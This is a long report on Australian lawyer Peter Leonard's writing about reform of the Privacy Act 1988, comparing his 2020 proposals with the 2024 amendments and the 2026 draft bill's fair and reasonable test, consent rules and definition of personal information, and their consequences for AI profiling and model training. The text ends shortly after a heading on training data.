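# Peter Leonard on Australian Privacy Act Reform and Its Consequences for AI

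## Peter Leonard and the reform of Australia's Privacy Act

Peter Leonard is an Australian lawyer and business consultant who specialises in data and technology. Since at least 2020 he has written about the weaknesses of the Privacy Act 1988, the federal law on how businesses and government agencies in Australia handle information about people. The Australian government began a formal review of the Act in October 2020. Parliament passed a first round of changes in 2024, and the second round is a draft bill that the government published for comment on 31 August 2026. Both rounds affect things that AI developers and their customers do every day, such as collecting data about people in bulk and letting software make decisions from it, although neither is specifically about AI.

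### Leonard's career and interests

Leonard helped found the Sydney law firm Gilbert + Tobin, which has grown from four partners to more than a hundred, and led its technology and communications practice for 28 years. He first dealt with consumer data as a competition problem, when his early clients were new telephone companies such as Optus. In ADMA's *Regulatory Spotlight*, an interview with the Australian trade association for data-driven marketing, he recalled that these companies faced monopolies that held all the customer data and used it to shut newcomers out.

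He retired from the partnership in 2017, but still assists the firm as a consultant, according to a University of New South Wales biography. His own consultancy, Data Synergies, helps organisations deal with the legal and ethical problems that data analytics, AI and automated decisions can cause. According to LexisNexis' *Peter Leonard*, many of his clients are data analytics companies, large corporations and government agencies with current data projects. He told ADMA that "a fair bit" of his work is in advertising and marketing technology.

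He also chairs ADMA's Regulatory and Advocacy Working Group, according to ADMA's *Peter Leonard*. He says part of the association's job is to argue digital marketers' case to government and regulators. Marketers depend on profiling (collecting or inferring a person's attributes, preferences or behaviour, whether or not anyone knows who the person is) and targeting (using that information to tailor what a business offers people or withholds from them). So Leonard advises data-driven businesses for a living and holds office in an association whose members stand to lose a good deal from strict privacy law.

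The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), also commissioned two long papers from him just before the review began. They are *Notice, Consent and Accountability* (2020) and its companion, *Privacy Harms*. The industry body for market research and data analytics has made him independent chair of the committee that oversees its privacy code, as Mediaweek reported in *ADIA names Peter Leonard as chair of its Privacy Compliance Committee*.

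Leonard's client list is not enough to conclude that he argues for weak rules. In Gilbert + Tobin's *Data Privacy in a Data and Algorithm Enabled World*, an article he wrote in 2020, he called privacy statutes around the world no longer fit for purpose. He faulted reform proposals for keeping "notice and choice" as their foundation, and he did not think that Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, was the answer either. Someone who only wanted to spare his clients trouble would be unlikely to criticise notice and choice, since businesses can comply fairly cheaply with notices and tick-boxes. But the critics whose case he set out want more organisational accountability, meaning that a business must be able to show that it keeps its uses of data under control, and Data Synergies sells help with that. His commercial interests could therefore favour either lighter or stricter rules, and they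 do not determine whether his arguments are sound.

Leonard has many public appointments, though some may have lapsed. He was among the first members of the New South Wales government's AI committee, according to iTnews' *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members*. The committee, now called the AI Review Committee, considers any AI system rated high or critical risk under the state's assessment framework, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. UNSW's undated biography lists him on that committee, and also on the state's statutory committee on information and privacy, as one of only two members from business. In March 2024 he joined the National Data Advisory Council, a federal body that advises on data sharing, according to the Office of the National Data Commissioner's *National Data Advisory Council Meeting Reports*. The Australian Cyber Conference's biography, *Peter Leonard*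 (2024), also lists him in an OECD expert group on AI, data and privacy.

The Data Standards Chair's *Competition and Consumer (Consumer Data Right—Data Standards Advisory Committee) Appointment 2025* (2025) made Leonard the "privacy representative" on the committee that advises on technical standards for the Consumer Data Right. Under this scheme, customers can have a bank or energy company pass their data to a competitor. His one-year term began on 1 August 2025 and has ended unless the chair renewed it. He was also a part-time Professor of Practice in UNSW's business school for years. The Org's *Peter Leonard*, a directory profile and not a strong source, lists him as an adjunct professor in the law faculty from January 2025, a post that may have replaced the earlier one.

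### How the Privacy Act works

The Act binds federal agencies and private organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million. It calls them APP entities, after the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) they must follow. State agencies mostly answer to state laws. Most businesses below the turnover threshold are exempt, about 2.3 million of them according to iTnews' *Gov to make automated decision-making transparent*, but small businesses that provide health services or trade in personal information must still comply. The Act also has exemptions for employee records, political activity and journalism, which the regulator discussed in OAIC's *Privacy Act Review*, its December 2020 submission to the review. A young AI company with few sales may therefore fall outside the Act, even if it trains its models on information about people.

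The thirteen APPs cover the collection, use, disclosure, accuracy and security of personal information, and they let people see and correct what an entity holds about them. Most are standards rather than detailed rules. For example, an entity must take "reasonable steps" to keep information secure, and what is reasonable depends on the circumstances.

The APPs protect little besides personal information, so its definition largely determines their scope. Personal information is information or an opinion about an identified or reasonably identifiable individual. It need not be true, so a model's wrong guess about a named person's health can count as personal information. The definition excludes de-identified information, which an entity has treated so that no individual is reasonably identifiable in the setting where the entity holds it. The 2026 draft would replace "about" with "relates to",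 according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Consultation paper* (2026), and so widen the definition.

The model behind these rules is called notice and consent. People are supposed to protect their own privacy by reading notices and then agreeing or refusing. A supermarket with a loyalty card, for example, may collect only the information it reasonably needs for its business. When it collects the information, or as soon as practicable afterwards, it must take reasonable steps to tell customers why it wants the information and who it usually shares such information with. It may then use the information for the purpose for which it collected it. Any other use requires the customer's consent or an exception. The most important exception in commerce covers a related use that the customer would reasonably expect. Sensitive information, such as health records, is subject to stricter rules,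 and the supermarket would normally need consent even to collect it.

If the supermarket now wants to train a model that predicts which customers are short of money, the legal argument will depend largely on how broadly it described its purposes at the start and on what customers would expect. The Act does not require consent to collect ordinary information, so in practice "notice and consent" is often just notice, and a company with a broadly worded privacy policy has a lot of freedom in how it uses the information.

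Leonard's 2020 article sets out the standard objections to notice and choice. The model requires people to understand a practice and then make a choice about it, but they often have no practical way to refuse it, or to accept one part and refuse another. He reports that critics call this "the privacy self-management problem" and want the law to supplement or replace notice and choice by requiring data collectors to demonstrate accountability. The regulator reached much the same view in OAIC's *Part 5*, the chapter on notice and consent in its 2020 submission. It wanted better notices and more meaningful consent, but thought data practices had become too complex for these to be enough, so it also asked for an overarching requirement that data handling be fair and reasonable. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the OAIC had commissioned Leonard's papers on these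 questions, one of them dated six months before the submission. However, many people with no connection to either had been making the same complaint for years.

By the time of the ADMA interview, Leonard thought regulators had already begun to look less at what organisations say about their use of data and more at the controls that hold them to those statements. He called the change "sensible and overdue".

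### The reform from 2020 to 2026

The review grew out of the Australian competition regulator's inquiry into digital platforms such as Google and Facebook, which ran from 2017 to 2019. The Attorney-General's Department then reviewed the whole Privacy Act. In October 2020 it published an issues paper, made up mostly of questions, and in October 2021 it published a discussion paper with specific proposals.

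The Australian Privacy Foundation (2022), a civil society group, complained in its response that the proposals were not all consistent with one another and that it could not tell which ones the department thought most important. Its own priorities were the definition of personal information, the exemptions, the elements of consent, the fair and reasonable test, and the right of individuals to sue. Much of the argument since then has been about items on that list.

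The department's final report came out in February 2023 with 116 proposals. Parliament had already raised the penalties for serious or repeated breaches. The government responded in September 2023, agreeing to 38 proposals, agreeing "in principle" to 68, and "noting" the other 10. Agreement in principle meant that the government would consult further before deciding whether to legislate. iTnews reported that the 38 included greater openness about automated decisions. The government agreed only in principle to remove the small business exemption and to create a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy.

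Those labels poorly predicted which reforms would come first. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 (the 2024 Act) created the right to sue, known to lawyers as the statutory tort, although the government had agreed to it only in principle a year earlier. The Act left the small business exemption in place. The government introduced the bill on 12 September 2024 and both houses had passed it by 29 November, according to the *Australia federal privacy reform infographic* of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). It became law with Royal Assent on 10 December 2024, according to *Draft Tranche 2 Privacy Reforms* (Read, Kallenbach and colleagues, 2026).

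The 2024 Act dealt with 23 of the proposals, according to *Second tranche of Australian Privacy Act reform*, a briefing by the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery. The tort took effect on 10 June 2025. From 10 December 2026, the Act also requires entities to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. An automated decision is one that a computer program makes, or substantially and directly helps to make.

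Most of the review's agenda was left for the second round. On 31 August 2026 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, released an exposure draft of the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026 for public comment before any bill goes to Parliament. *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), from the Attorney-General's portfolio, puts four measures first: the fair and reasonable test, a right to have large platforms erase personal information, stronger standards for consent, and limits on trading in personal information without clear permission.

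The package has about 40 proposals, about 30 of them from the review, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *One giant leap* (2026). Not all of them are in the draft text, and the department's consultation paper describes some as still subject to policy design. *A new era for privacy* (2026), from Allens, another large law firm, rates the draft as potentially the biggest overhaul since the Australian Privacy Principles took effect in 2014. Gilbert + Tobin sees a "decisive shift" in the government's approach, but this judgement should not be attributed to Leonard, who left the firm's partnership nine years earlier.

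After six years of review, the public had less than three weeks to comment, in submissions of around 1,000 words each, before the consultation closed on 18 September 2026. The government had said it planned to introduce legislation before the end of the year, and Thomsons understood in *A further stage of privacy reform* (2026) that it also aimed to pass it by December. That now looks unlikely, as news searches in early December 2026 found no report of the bill entering Parliament. The Attorney-General's Department's official consultation page, *Privacy Reform* (2026), describes the bill as "subject to further consideration by government", and Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia’s Privacy Act reforms* (2026) warned in September that the government might amend it or not proceed. A separate bill on automated decisions by federal agencies, from the independent member Kate Chaney, reached the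 House of Representatives on 7 September, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

Leonard's main papers on these subjects date from 2020, before the government had proposed anything specific, so they bear on the ideas behind the draft bill but not on its wording. His later contributions include talks, which IAPP's *Peter Leonard* lists by title, but the titles are weak evidence of what he argued. The table lists each reform beside the work in which he discussed that subject.

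| Reform | Legal status in early December 2026 | Where Leonard addressed the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and reasonable test | In the 2026 draft bill; not law | Leonard's *Notice, Consent and Accountability* and *Privacy Harms*; a 2024 talk on fair and reasonable consumer profiling |
| Stronger standards for consent | In the 2026 draft bill; not law | Leonard's *Notice, Consent and Accountability* |
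| Wider definition of personal information | In the 2026 draft bill; not law | *Data Privacy in a Data and Algorithm Enabled World*, which also considers surveillance of people who may not be identifiable |
| Disclosure of automated decisions | In the 2024 Act; begins on 10 December 2026 | A talk in Sydney in May 2025, "Considerations in Automated Decision Making" |
| Statutory tort for serious invasions of privacy | In the 2024 Act; in force since 10 June 2025 | No title on the tort in the IAPP list of his talks and articles |

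## The fair and reasonable test

Under the fair and reasonable test, a business could no longer rely on consent alone to justify how it handles people's information. The handling would also have to be objectively fair and reasonable in the circumstances. Leonard drafted a similar rule for the OAIC in June 2020, six years before the government published its own. His version was stricter in places, and he doubted that any such test would achieve much by itself.

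### Leonard's case against relying on consent

In *Notice, Consent and Accountability*, Leonard started from the observation that hardly anyone reads privacy policies and most people tap "I agree" regardless of what comes before it. He knew of no convincing evidence on whether clearer notices would change this. A notice short enough to read will also leave out most of what happens to the data.

Leonard suggested that people who never change their privacy settings may not understand how unexpected sharing and use of their data can hurt them. He offered this as part of an answer to the objection that such people don't care much about privacy, so a regulator shouldn't step in on their behalf. His explanation is hard to test, because people who don't know about a risk behave much like people who don't mind it.

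Leonard's argument about incentives is stronger. If customers nearly always agree, a law that requires consent more often gives companies a reason to ask for more. People then face more requests and pay less attention to each one. He called this "debasing the currency of consent" and wanted to save consent for the occasions when it matters. He also expected stricter consent rules to favour the largest platforms, because people will agree to almost anything to keep using a service they feel they cannot do without, and they don't feel that way about a small competitor.

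Leonard also did not think the legal category of sensitive information was a good guide to risk. A patient whose doctor orders a blood test has a fair idea of where the results will go, while someone browsing the web has very little idea which advertising companies receive the browsing data. Leonard thought the browsing might deserve the more prominent notice, even though health information is legally sensitive and most browsing data is not. He did not expect consumer law to provide the missing protection either. Its ban on unfair contract terms may not cover privacy policies, which are not clearly contracts, and data often passes to companies with which the customer has no dealings.

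He therefore wanted to put more of the burden on organisations. The Act did not require them to identify and reduce the significant privacy harms their practices might cause. Without such a duty, he thought, many privacy impact assessments (studies of how a project will affect people's privacy) would remain checklists for drafting notices. In the companion paper, *Privacy Harms*, Leonard recommended that every APP entity run a comprehensive privacy program and meet a new standard of care, and that the Act list examples of privacy harms. He did not want to make impact assessments compulsory, given the other duties he was proposing.

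### The composite provision

Leonard also drafted a "composite provision", modelled mainly on Canadian law, to supplement the APPs. PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for the private sector, lets organisations handle personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. Canadian courts ask how sensitive the information is, whether the organisation has a genuine need, whether the practice would meet that need, whether a less invasive method would work as well at a similar cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefit. Canada's privacy commissioner has also named "no-go zones", such as profiling that leads to unlawful discrimination. Leonard preferred the Canadian approach to Australia's existing rule that entities must collect information by "lawful and fair means", which covers only how they obtain it, although most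 of the harm comes later, when someone uses or shares it.

His provision keeps the rule about fair and lawful means and adds three conditions. The handling of the information must not be known or reasonably likely to cause the affected person significant harm, including harm caused by another organisation that receives the information. It must not intrude unreasonably on the person's affairs, and a reasonable person must consider it appropriate. In applying these conditions, the entity must consider eleven factors, including consent, benefits and the quality of its own safeguards.

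The provision expressly covers the use of "algorithmic methods derived from analysis of personal information" to treat people differently. In a footnote, Leonard explained that he meant this to cover personalisation by algorithms derived from training data. An AI developer would therefore have to satisfy the provision when training a model on customer records, and a business would also have to satisfy it when using the model to sort people.

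In *Privacy Harms*, Leonard declined to treat damage to society, such as a loss of public trust, as a separate kind of privacy harm, because businesses would struggle to define and measure it. But he did make societal benefit and detriment one of the eleven factors. He cited a draft law by the Information Accountability Foundation that defines benefit as a gain for the general public, such as cheaper or better health care, that is distinct from the company's own.

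The weakest part of the provision is its first condition, which is absolute as drafted. The eleven factors may help decide whether harm is likely or significant, but if it is both, the provision allows no benefit to justify it. A lender that scores applicants with a model knows it will turn some of them down, and the Canadian guidance Leonard quotes counts financial loss as significant harm. Read literally, his provision might outlaw accurate credit scoring. He probably did not intend this, since he wrote elsewhere about reducing risks and managing those that remain, but in the provision that idea appears only among the factors.

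Leonard returned to the subject in January 2022 with *Data privacy, fairness and privacy harms in an algorithm and AI enabled world*, a submission on the government's discussion paper. Web searches did not turn up a copy, and the main public account, UNSW BusinessThink's *AI and surveillance drive rising concerns over data privacy*, calls it a "design manifesto" for the Act but does not list its recommendations. In the same article, Leonard said that many concerns about AI are really about profiling that leads businesses to treat people differently, which is usually legal even where people find it unfair or did not expect it. He also said that the law is usually less than a third of the issue when he advises businesses on AI and advanced analytics, and that many of the other problems concern how managers make decisions about data.

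### The test in the 2026 draft bill

The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026) contains the government's version of the test, as a new APP 3. An APP entity could collect, use or disclose personal information only if doing so was lawful and "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". Read and colleagues point out that, because of the lawfulness requirement, an entity that handled information in breach of another part of the Act would also breach APP 3.

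The entity would have to consider seven matters:

- whether a reasonable person would expect the handling
- whether it relates to the entity's functions or activities
- whether the entity is transparent about its means and purposes
- whether less information, or information that is not personal, would serve the purpose
- whether the person has a genuine choice
- the impact on privacy and the risk of harm, including whether these are proportionate to the benefits
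- the best interests of the child, if the information relates to a child

The Attorney-General's Department explains in its consultation paper that an entity should weigh these matters together. No single matter is decisive, an entity does not have to satisfy them all, and the list is not exhaustive. The fairness requirement would not apply where the law requires or authorises the handling, or in listed situations such as a serious threat to someone's life.

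The new principle, with a separate one on consent, would replace APP 3 (collecting information), APP 4 (information an entity receives without asking for it) and APP 6 (use and disclosure). An entity would no longer need consent to use information for an unexpected or unrelated purpose. It would need consent, with exceptions, to collect sensitive information. A private organisation would also need consent to trade personal information, which means disclosing it for direct marketing or in return for money or something else of value. Even with consent, the handling would have to be fair and reasonable.

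The table sets Leonard's conditions and factors beside their nearest equivalents in the draft. The matches are inferred from the two texts, and Leonard has not made this comparison himself.

| Leonard's provision (2020) | Draft APP 3 (2026) |
|---|---|
| Significant harm must not be a known or likely result; the likelihood and extent of harm are also a factor | Risk of harm is a factor, and benefits can outweigh it |
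| No unreasonable intrusion on the person's affairs | Impact on privacy is a factor |
| A reasonable person would consider the handling appropriate | A reasonable person would expect the handling |
| Transparency, and whether the person is likely to understand any significant effect | Transparency about means and purposes |
| Unambiguous, affirmative consent | Genuine choice |
| Benefit to the person | Benefit to the person or to the entity |
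| Benefit or detriment to society | No equivalent |
| Consistency with the relationship between person and entity | No separate factor, but the department treats the relationship as part of what people would expect |
| A legitimate business purpose, with effects that are necessary and proportionate to it | A link to the entity's functions or activities, use of no more information than necessary, and proportionality |
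| Documented policies and safeguards, and how far all controls together reduce the risk | No separate factor, but the department counts steps to reduce harm as part of proportionality |
| Guidance from the Commissioner | Not a factor, but the OAIC will publish guidance |
| Particular attention to people who are young, vulnerable or at risk | The best interests of a child are a primary consideration; the department mentions vulnerable people under proportionality |

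The treatment of harm is probably the most important difference. Almost any model that ranks people will disadvantage some of them, so a test that weighs harm against benefit is more workable than Leonard's absolute condition. But weighing also makes it easier for companies to convince themselves that harmful handling is justified. The department tries to limit this by saying that handling is unlikely to be proportionate if it puts individuals at significant risk and mainly benefits the entity.

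The change from "appropriate" to "expect" could weaken the test. Many people expect a free app to track them and still think it shouldn't. The department says in its consultation paper that expectations depend partly on community standards, and that a practice does not become expected just because a privacy policy mentions it. Both points help, but neither is in the bill.

Society's interests could matter a good deal to AI developers. A model that learns to detect disease from medical scans may help later patients a great deal but do little for the patients whose scans trained it. The draft's proportionality factor mentions only benefits to the individual and the entity. A court could still consider the public benefit, since the list is not exhaustive, but the list would not require it to. The draft's separate exceptions for research would cover some of this work.

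Leonard also meant his provision to operate alongside the existing APPs. In *Privacy Harms*, he thought a separate rule on data minimisation (using no more data than necessary) would add little, but he assumed that the main rules in APPs 3 and 6 would stay. The draft repeals those rules, so it needs its own minimisation factor.

### A retailer's loyalty-card records

Suppose a retailer has years of loyalty-card records and wants to train a model to predict what each customer will buy next. Under the draft, it would have to consider all seven factors, not only its original purposes and its customers' expectations. The test would also apply to records collected before the new rules began, if the retailer used them afterwards.

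Most customers probably expect a shop to study their purchases and send them offers, and doing so clearly relates to selling goods. Transparency would depend on whether the retailer had explained the practice in plain language where customers would see it. Minimisation is harder to satisfy, because if the retailer only wants to predict how much bread each shop will sell, sales totals would be enough and it would struggle to justify training on individual histories. Predicting one customer's next purchase requires individual histories, but probably not names or street addresses. Customers have some choice because they can shop without a card, but a simple way to opt out of the training would give them more. If the only result is a better choice of coupons, the risk of harm is small. The retailer would probably pass the test without asking for consent.

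The answer could change depending on how the retailer used the model. If it charged more to customers the model predicted would buy anyway, it would benefit at their expense. If it sold the predictions to food manufacturers, that would be a trade, which requires consent. If it worked out from purchases who had diabetes, it would be collecting health information, which also requires consent. An outside AI company could process the records on the retailer's documented instructions without the arrangement counting as a trade. But the arrangement probably would count as one if the company gave the retailer a discount in return for keeping the records to train its own models.

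Leonard's provision would also require the retailer to consider whether it had tested and documented its safeguards, and to answer for significant harm that the food manufacturers were likely to cause with the information it sold them.

### How new the test is

IDM's *Australia is eyeing a world‑first ‘fair and reasonable’ test for data collection* (2026) describes the draft test as a world first. In *Privacy Harms*, Leonard had recommended that Australia follow good global practice but "not be a front-runner". The idea is not new, though, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Canada already has a similar rule, and Leonard wrote in his 2020 article for Gilbert + Tobin that the GDPR broadly requires data handling to be necessary and proportionate to a reasonable outcome. The draft is unusual in relying so heavily on a single test after repealing the older rules about purpose. Someone who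 still held Leonard's 2020 view would have more reason to worry about that repeal than about the test.

In 2023 Leonard called the government's proposal a pivot away from the GDPR's focus on consent. That description fits the consent banners Europeans click through every day better than it fits the GDPR's text, in which consent is only one of several grounds for using data. Another is "legitimate interests", which involves asking whether the organisation has a legitimate purpose, whether it needs the data for that purpose, and whether the person's interests override its own. Those questions are close to the draft's factors, and Leonard had praised this ground in 2020 as a sensible innovation. The clearer difference is that a European company has to find a legal ground for each use, whereas an Australian one would apply the same test to nearly every use.

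The draft still relies on consent in some places. The Attorney-General's Department intends "trade" to include disclosures through cookies and tracking pixels in automated online advertising. If websites had to seek consent for all of these, Australians could face the flood of requests Leonard warned about. He had also singled out online advertising as a business that people barely understand, so his 2020 arguments count both for and against requiring consent here.

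### Whether the test is too vague

The main practical objection is that a business cannot know in advance how a regulator or court will weigh seven unranked factors. Leonard made a similar point in 2020 about the law on unfair contract terms. He wrote that judgments about one contract are of limited help with the next because so much depends on context. In its *Submission in response to the Privacy Act Review* (2022), ADMA warned that expanding principles-based requirements "readily leads to unintended consequences" and asked for reforms that deal with known harms. Its idea of a known harm seems rather narrow, since it also asserted that targeted advertising causes no privacy harms when companies govern it properly. ADMA cited Leonard's 2022 submission in a footnote, but the citation does not show that he shares these views.

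The objection is right that uncertainty is a burden, especially for small firms without lawyers. But the present law is also imprecise, because it already depends on what is "reasonably necessary" and what people would "reasonably expect". Canadian courts turned one sentence of PIPEDA into five usable questions. More detailed rules would also date quickly. Crompton and Shao (2026) describe the draft as "technology-agnostic", whereas a law written around loyalty cards or smart glasses would need amending with each new product.

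A harder problem is that the company that wants the data would be the first to judge what is fair. Leonard supported objective tests of reasonableness in 2020, but he saw reasonable evidence from Europe and Canada that such tests were unlikely to improve privacy much unless the law also made organisations show that they had their data practices under control. APP 1 already requires organisations to take reasonable steps to set up systems for complying with the principles, and these would have to cover the new test. The draft adds duties to prepare for data breaches and to check security regularly. It does not add the comprehensive privacy program that Leonard recommended, and its seven factors do not include safeguards. If he read the foreign evidence correctly, the government has adopted the test but left out much of what it needs to work.

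## When data used by AI counts as personal information

The fair and reasonable test would apply only to personal information, like nearly every current rule in the Privacy Act. But an AI system can treat people differently without identifying them, so a business might avoid the test by keeping names out of its data. Leonard identified this gap in 2020 and analysed the relevant law in 2024. The 2026 draft bill would close much of the gap, mostly by changing a few definitions.

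### Treating people differently without identifying them

In *Privacy Harms*, Leonard used the term "algorithmic effects upon individuals" for particular outcomes that systems produce for one person, or a small group, without using information that identifies them. (He avoided "profiling" because lawyers associated it with a narrower European rule on automated decisions.) He wrote that the APPs do not apply to such effects, however harmful. For example, without knowing a user's name, a website might recognise their returning browser by a random code, infer from its history that the user is short of money, and advertise expensive loans to that browser.

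The UNSW BusinessThink article that quotes Leonard on profiling uses insurance as an example. Insurance stays affordable because people who never claim help pay for those who do. If an insurer can predict who will claim, it can avoid those people and charge everyone else less. The people it avoids then pay more elsewhere or go without. An insurer that quotes a price to a named applicant is using personal information, and the Act applies. But it could do much of the sorting before anyone applies, by not advertising to web browsers whose history suggests a chronic illness. People who never see an offer are unlikely to complain, because they don't know they missed one.

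Leonard wanted the law to regulate practices like this where they carried a significant risk of harm, even if the business used only pseudonyms. He left open whether the Privacy Act was the right place for such rules, and mentioned a separate law on algorithmic effects as an alternative. His doubt is reasonable, because someone who cannot get insurance suffers the same harm whether the insurer inferred the illness or asked about it, and a rule about insurance would cover both cases. But the same technique works in lending, retail and recruitment, and a separate rule for each industry would leave gaps.

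### When a profile is personal information

Leonard set out his view of the present law in "Targeted advertising and profiling", an article in the April 2024 issue of the *Privacy Law Bulletin*. The journal's general editor, Givoni (2024), asked in *The intersection between privacy, business and marketing law* whether businesses can infer people's health conditions or political views from seemingly innocuous data. Leonard addressed the prior question of whether making an inference counts as collecting information.

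In Leonard's view, a company that infers that an identifiable customer is pregnant and chooses her advertisements accordingly has collected information about her. The company could argue that it collected nothing because it worked the fact out for itself and obtained nothing from anyone, but Leonard thought this argument "legally weak". The OAIC has since taken the same view of AI in its October 2024 guidance on commercially available AI products, which treats using AI to generate or infer personal information as a form of collection.

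All of this assumes that the customer is identifiable, which Leonard considered the harder question. Businesses often track people by a code, such as a cookie, a device number or a loyalty-card number. He argued that whether a person is identifiable depends on the whole setting in which a business holds the data, including its systems, working practices, contracts and who else has access. The legal test is whether someone with access could identify the person, even if they never have and don't intend to. The same record can therefore be personal information for a company with a table that links codes to names, but not for one without such a table or any practical way to get one. A contract that forbids re-identification is not enough without reliable technical and operational controls.

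Leonard's example is location data from mobile phones. Suppose a company holds a month of locations for a phone that it knows only as a number. Most nights the phone is at one house, and most weekdays it is at one office. Four people may live in the house and two hundred may work in the office, but probably only one person does both. Anyone who can find out who lives at the address and who works for the firm can put a name to the whole record, including any visits to a clinic or a church. Deleting names does not prevent this. Leonard's article implies that the company is probably handling personal information unless it obscures the start and end points of trips well enough. The OAIC's guidance puts the acceptable risk of re-identification at "very low", while the government prefers "low or remote". Leonard saw no real difference between the two.

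Leonard wrote that, on the commonly accepted legal view, the Act does not regulate the de-identification of personal information, even though a business has to work on the information to de-identify it. He noted that some privacy advocates disagree. There is good reason for the accepted view, since removing identities protects people and the Act already requires entities to destroy or de-identify information they no longer need. But it also lets businesses avoid the limits on the purposes for which they can use personal information. A retailer that is not allowed to use its customers' records for an unexpected project might still be free to de-identify the records and go ahead.

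Leonard sees this freedom as limited once data leaves the controlled setting. The business must then assess the risk again, considering what the recipient could do with the data, whether it will keep to its contract, and whether an intruder might steal the data. If the output is an attribute attached to a known customer, the business is probably disclosing personal information, or the recipient is collecting it, even if the analysis used only anonymous data. Aggregate results, such as how well an advertising campaign worked, may not be personal information. He thought many organisations failed to check their outputs properly.

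That failure is a particular problem for data clean rooms, which are services that let companies match their customer data under controls on what any of them can take out. Some companies cite their use of clean rooms as proof that they do not use personal information for advertising without consent. On Leonard's analysis, whether that is true depends on how well the controls work and what data comes out. In a set of slides, *Navigating pixel and tracking code reforms and enforcement*, Leonard (2025) asked when data used to sort audiences into segments is not information about a reasonably identifiable person, but he left the question open. The slides are mainly about tracking pixels, small pieces of code that send data about what visitors do on a website, often to another company such as a social media platform. Leonard noted that pixels had become an enforcement priority for the OAIC, which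 considers covert collection of personal information likely to be unfair. He described an audit of a company's pixels as only a very early step.

### The dispute with Kemp over data enrichment

Katharine Kemp, a legal academic at UNSW, thinks the Act already prohibits a good deal of commercial profiling. APP 3.6 requires a private organisation to collect personal information only from the person concerned, unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. In *This law makes it illegal for companies to collect third-party data*, Kemp (2022) applied the rule to "data enrichment", in which a company that has a customer's name and email address gets further details from other companies. She argued that this is illegal if the company could reasonably have asked the customer. UNSW BusinessThink reported in *Are companies illegally collecting third-party data to profile you?* that there was no published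 case of the rule being enforced against data enrichment, and that at least one major data broker had asked the government to remove the rule.

Leonard replied that APP 3.6 applies only to information about a reasonably identifiable person. If a business draws inferences about unidentified people in a properly controlled setting, it isn't collecting personal information and so cannot breach the rule. This is correct, but it does not cover Kemp's main example, in which a company adds purchased details to the file of a customer it knows by name. That customer is identifiable, and Leonard accepted elsewhere in the article that adding attributes to the files of known customers is likely to involve a disclosure or collection of personal information. On his own analysis, APP 3.6 applies to ordinary data enrichment, and the company would have to show that asking the customer was unreasonable or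 impracticable. He and Kemp disagree only about people whom a business tracks by code. Whether the rule applies to them depends on the quality of the business's controls, which outsiders can rarely check.

The draft bill would make the dispute moot by repealing APP 3.6. There would be no separate rule about where a company got its information, though the Attorney-General's Department says the source would still be relevant to whether the collection was fair. The broker would no longer be bound by APP 3.6, but would normally need each person's consent to sell their information. A company that made its own inferences would not be trading information, so it would usually need consent only if the inference was sensitive. It would also have to pass the fair and reasonable test.

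### What the draft bill changes

The draft's change from "about" to "relates to" would extend the definition of personal information to some data it now excludes. The lawyer Andrew Hii explained in the same issue of the *Privacy Law Bulletin* that telecommunications metadata did not count as "about" the phone's user in the 2017 Telstra case, although it could reveal things about that user. It probably would count under the new wording. In the department's example, a building inspector's findings on storm damage relate to the building, but they also relate to the inspector if a regulator later uses the report to investigate the inspector for negligence. Similarly, readings from a car's sensors may relate only to the car until an insurer feeds them into an AI model that scores the driver. Leonard expected the new wording to matter less for profiling, because an inference about someone's tastes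 or habits is usually already about them.

A note to the new definition is probably more important for profiling. Under it, a person can be identifiable without a name if the information allows someone to recognise them, single them out or otherwise deal with them as a distinct individual. The website that advertised expensive loans to one browser would be singling someone out in this way. The note would therefore close much of the gap Leonard described in 2020. It would also weaken his 2024 argument about codes, which depended largely on whether anyone could trace a code back to a person, because treating the person behind the code differently may be enough to make them identifiable.

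The note's reach is uncertain. The draft bill separately defines a person as "reasonably identifiable" if someone could identify them by combining the information with other reasonably available information. A company could argue that singling out a browser does not identify a person, particularly if a family shares the computer. The Act would still not cover systems that sort people by group or circumstance. For example, an insurer could choose not to advertise on web pages about diabetes without needing information about any individual.

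Under the draft, inferring personal information counts as collecting it if the entity generates or derives the information for inclusion in a record, and the department mentions AI as one way of doing so. The rule for sensitive information is more complicated. A business that takes an order for a halal meal does not collect information about the customer's religion just by taking the order. If it later uses the order to infer the customer's religion and send marketing about a religious festival, it collects that information when it first records or uses the inference. This distinction could be hard to apply to AI, because a model might learn to treat people who order halal meals differently without producing a label for their religion. The draft covers information that a business uses "as sensitive information" if the circumstances indicate this, so applying the rule would depend largely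 on whether a regulator could work out what the model was doing.

In 2024 Leonard warned that Australia was on course to regulate consumer profiling more heavily than the EU, California, Japan or Korea. He was responding to the government's 2023 proposals, which included special rules for "targeting". The table compares the proposals he discussed with the draft.

| Proposals Leonard discussed in 2024 | Draft bill in 2026 |
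|---|---|
| Rules on "targeting" cover even de-identified information and information about unidentified people | No "targeting" category; the direct marketing rules apply only if a business selects people using their personal information |
| An unqualified right to opt out of targeted advertising | A right to opt out of direct marketing, but services that earn money from it may offer different terms to people who do |
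| A ban on targeting based on sensitive information, except for socially beneficial content | No such ban; collecting sensitive information usually requires consent |
| A duty to explain the use of algorithms and profiling to recommend content | No separate duty; entities must take reasonable steps to tell people the purposes of collection |
| Trade in personal information only with express consent | Consent required, but it may be implied if it is unambiguous |

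Leonard's warning was a fair reading of the 2023 proposals, but it does not fit the draft well. The note on singling people out restores some of the wider coverage. The consent rule for trading personal information is also stricter than the Californian rules he described, which require businesses to let people opt out of sharing for advertising across websites. But the draft is not obviously more burdensome than European law. The GDPR treats singling a person out as one way of identifying them, and it restricts some fully automated decisions, which the draft does not.

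### Training data, models and outputs

Leonard's 2024 article is about advertising and profiling, and does not discuss how developers train models. Much of the analysis below therefore extends his reasoning to model training.

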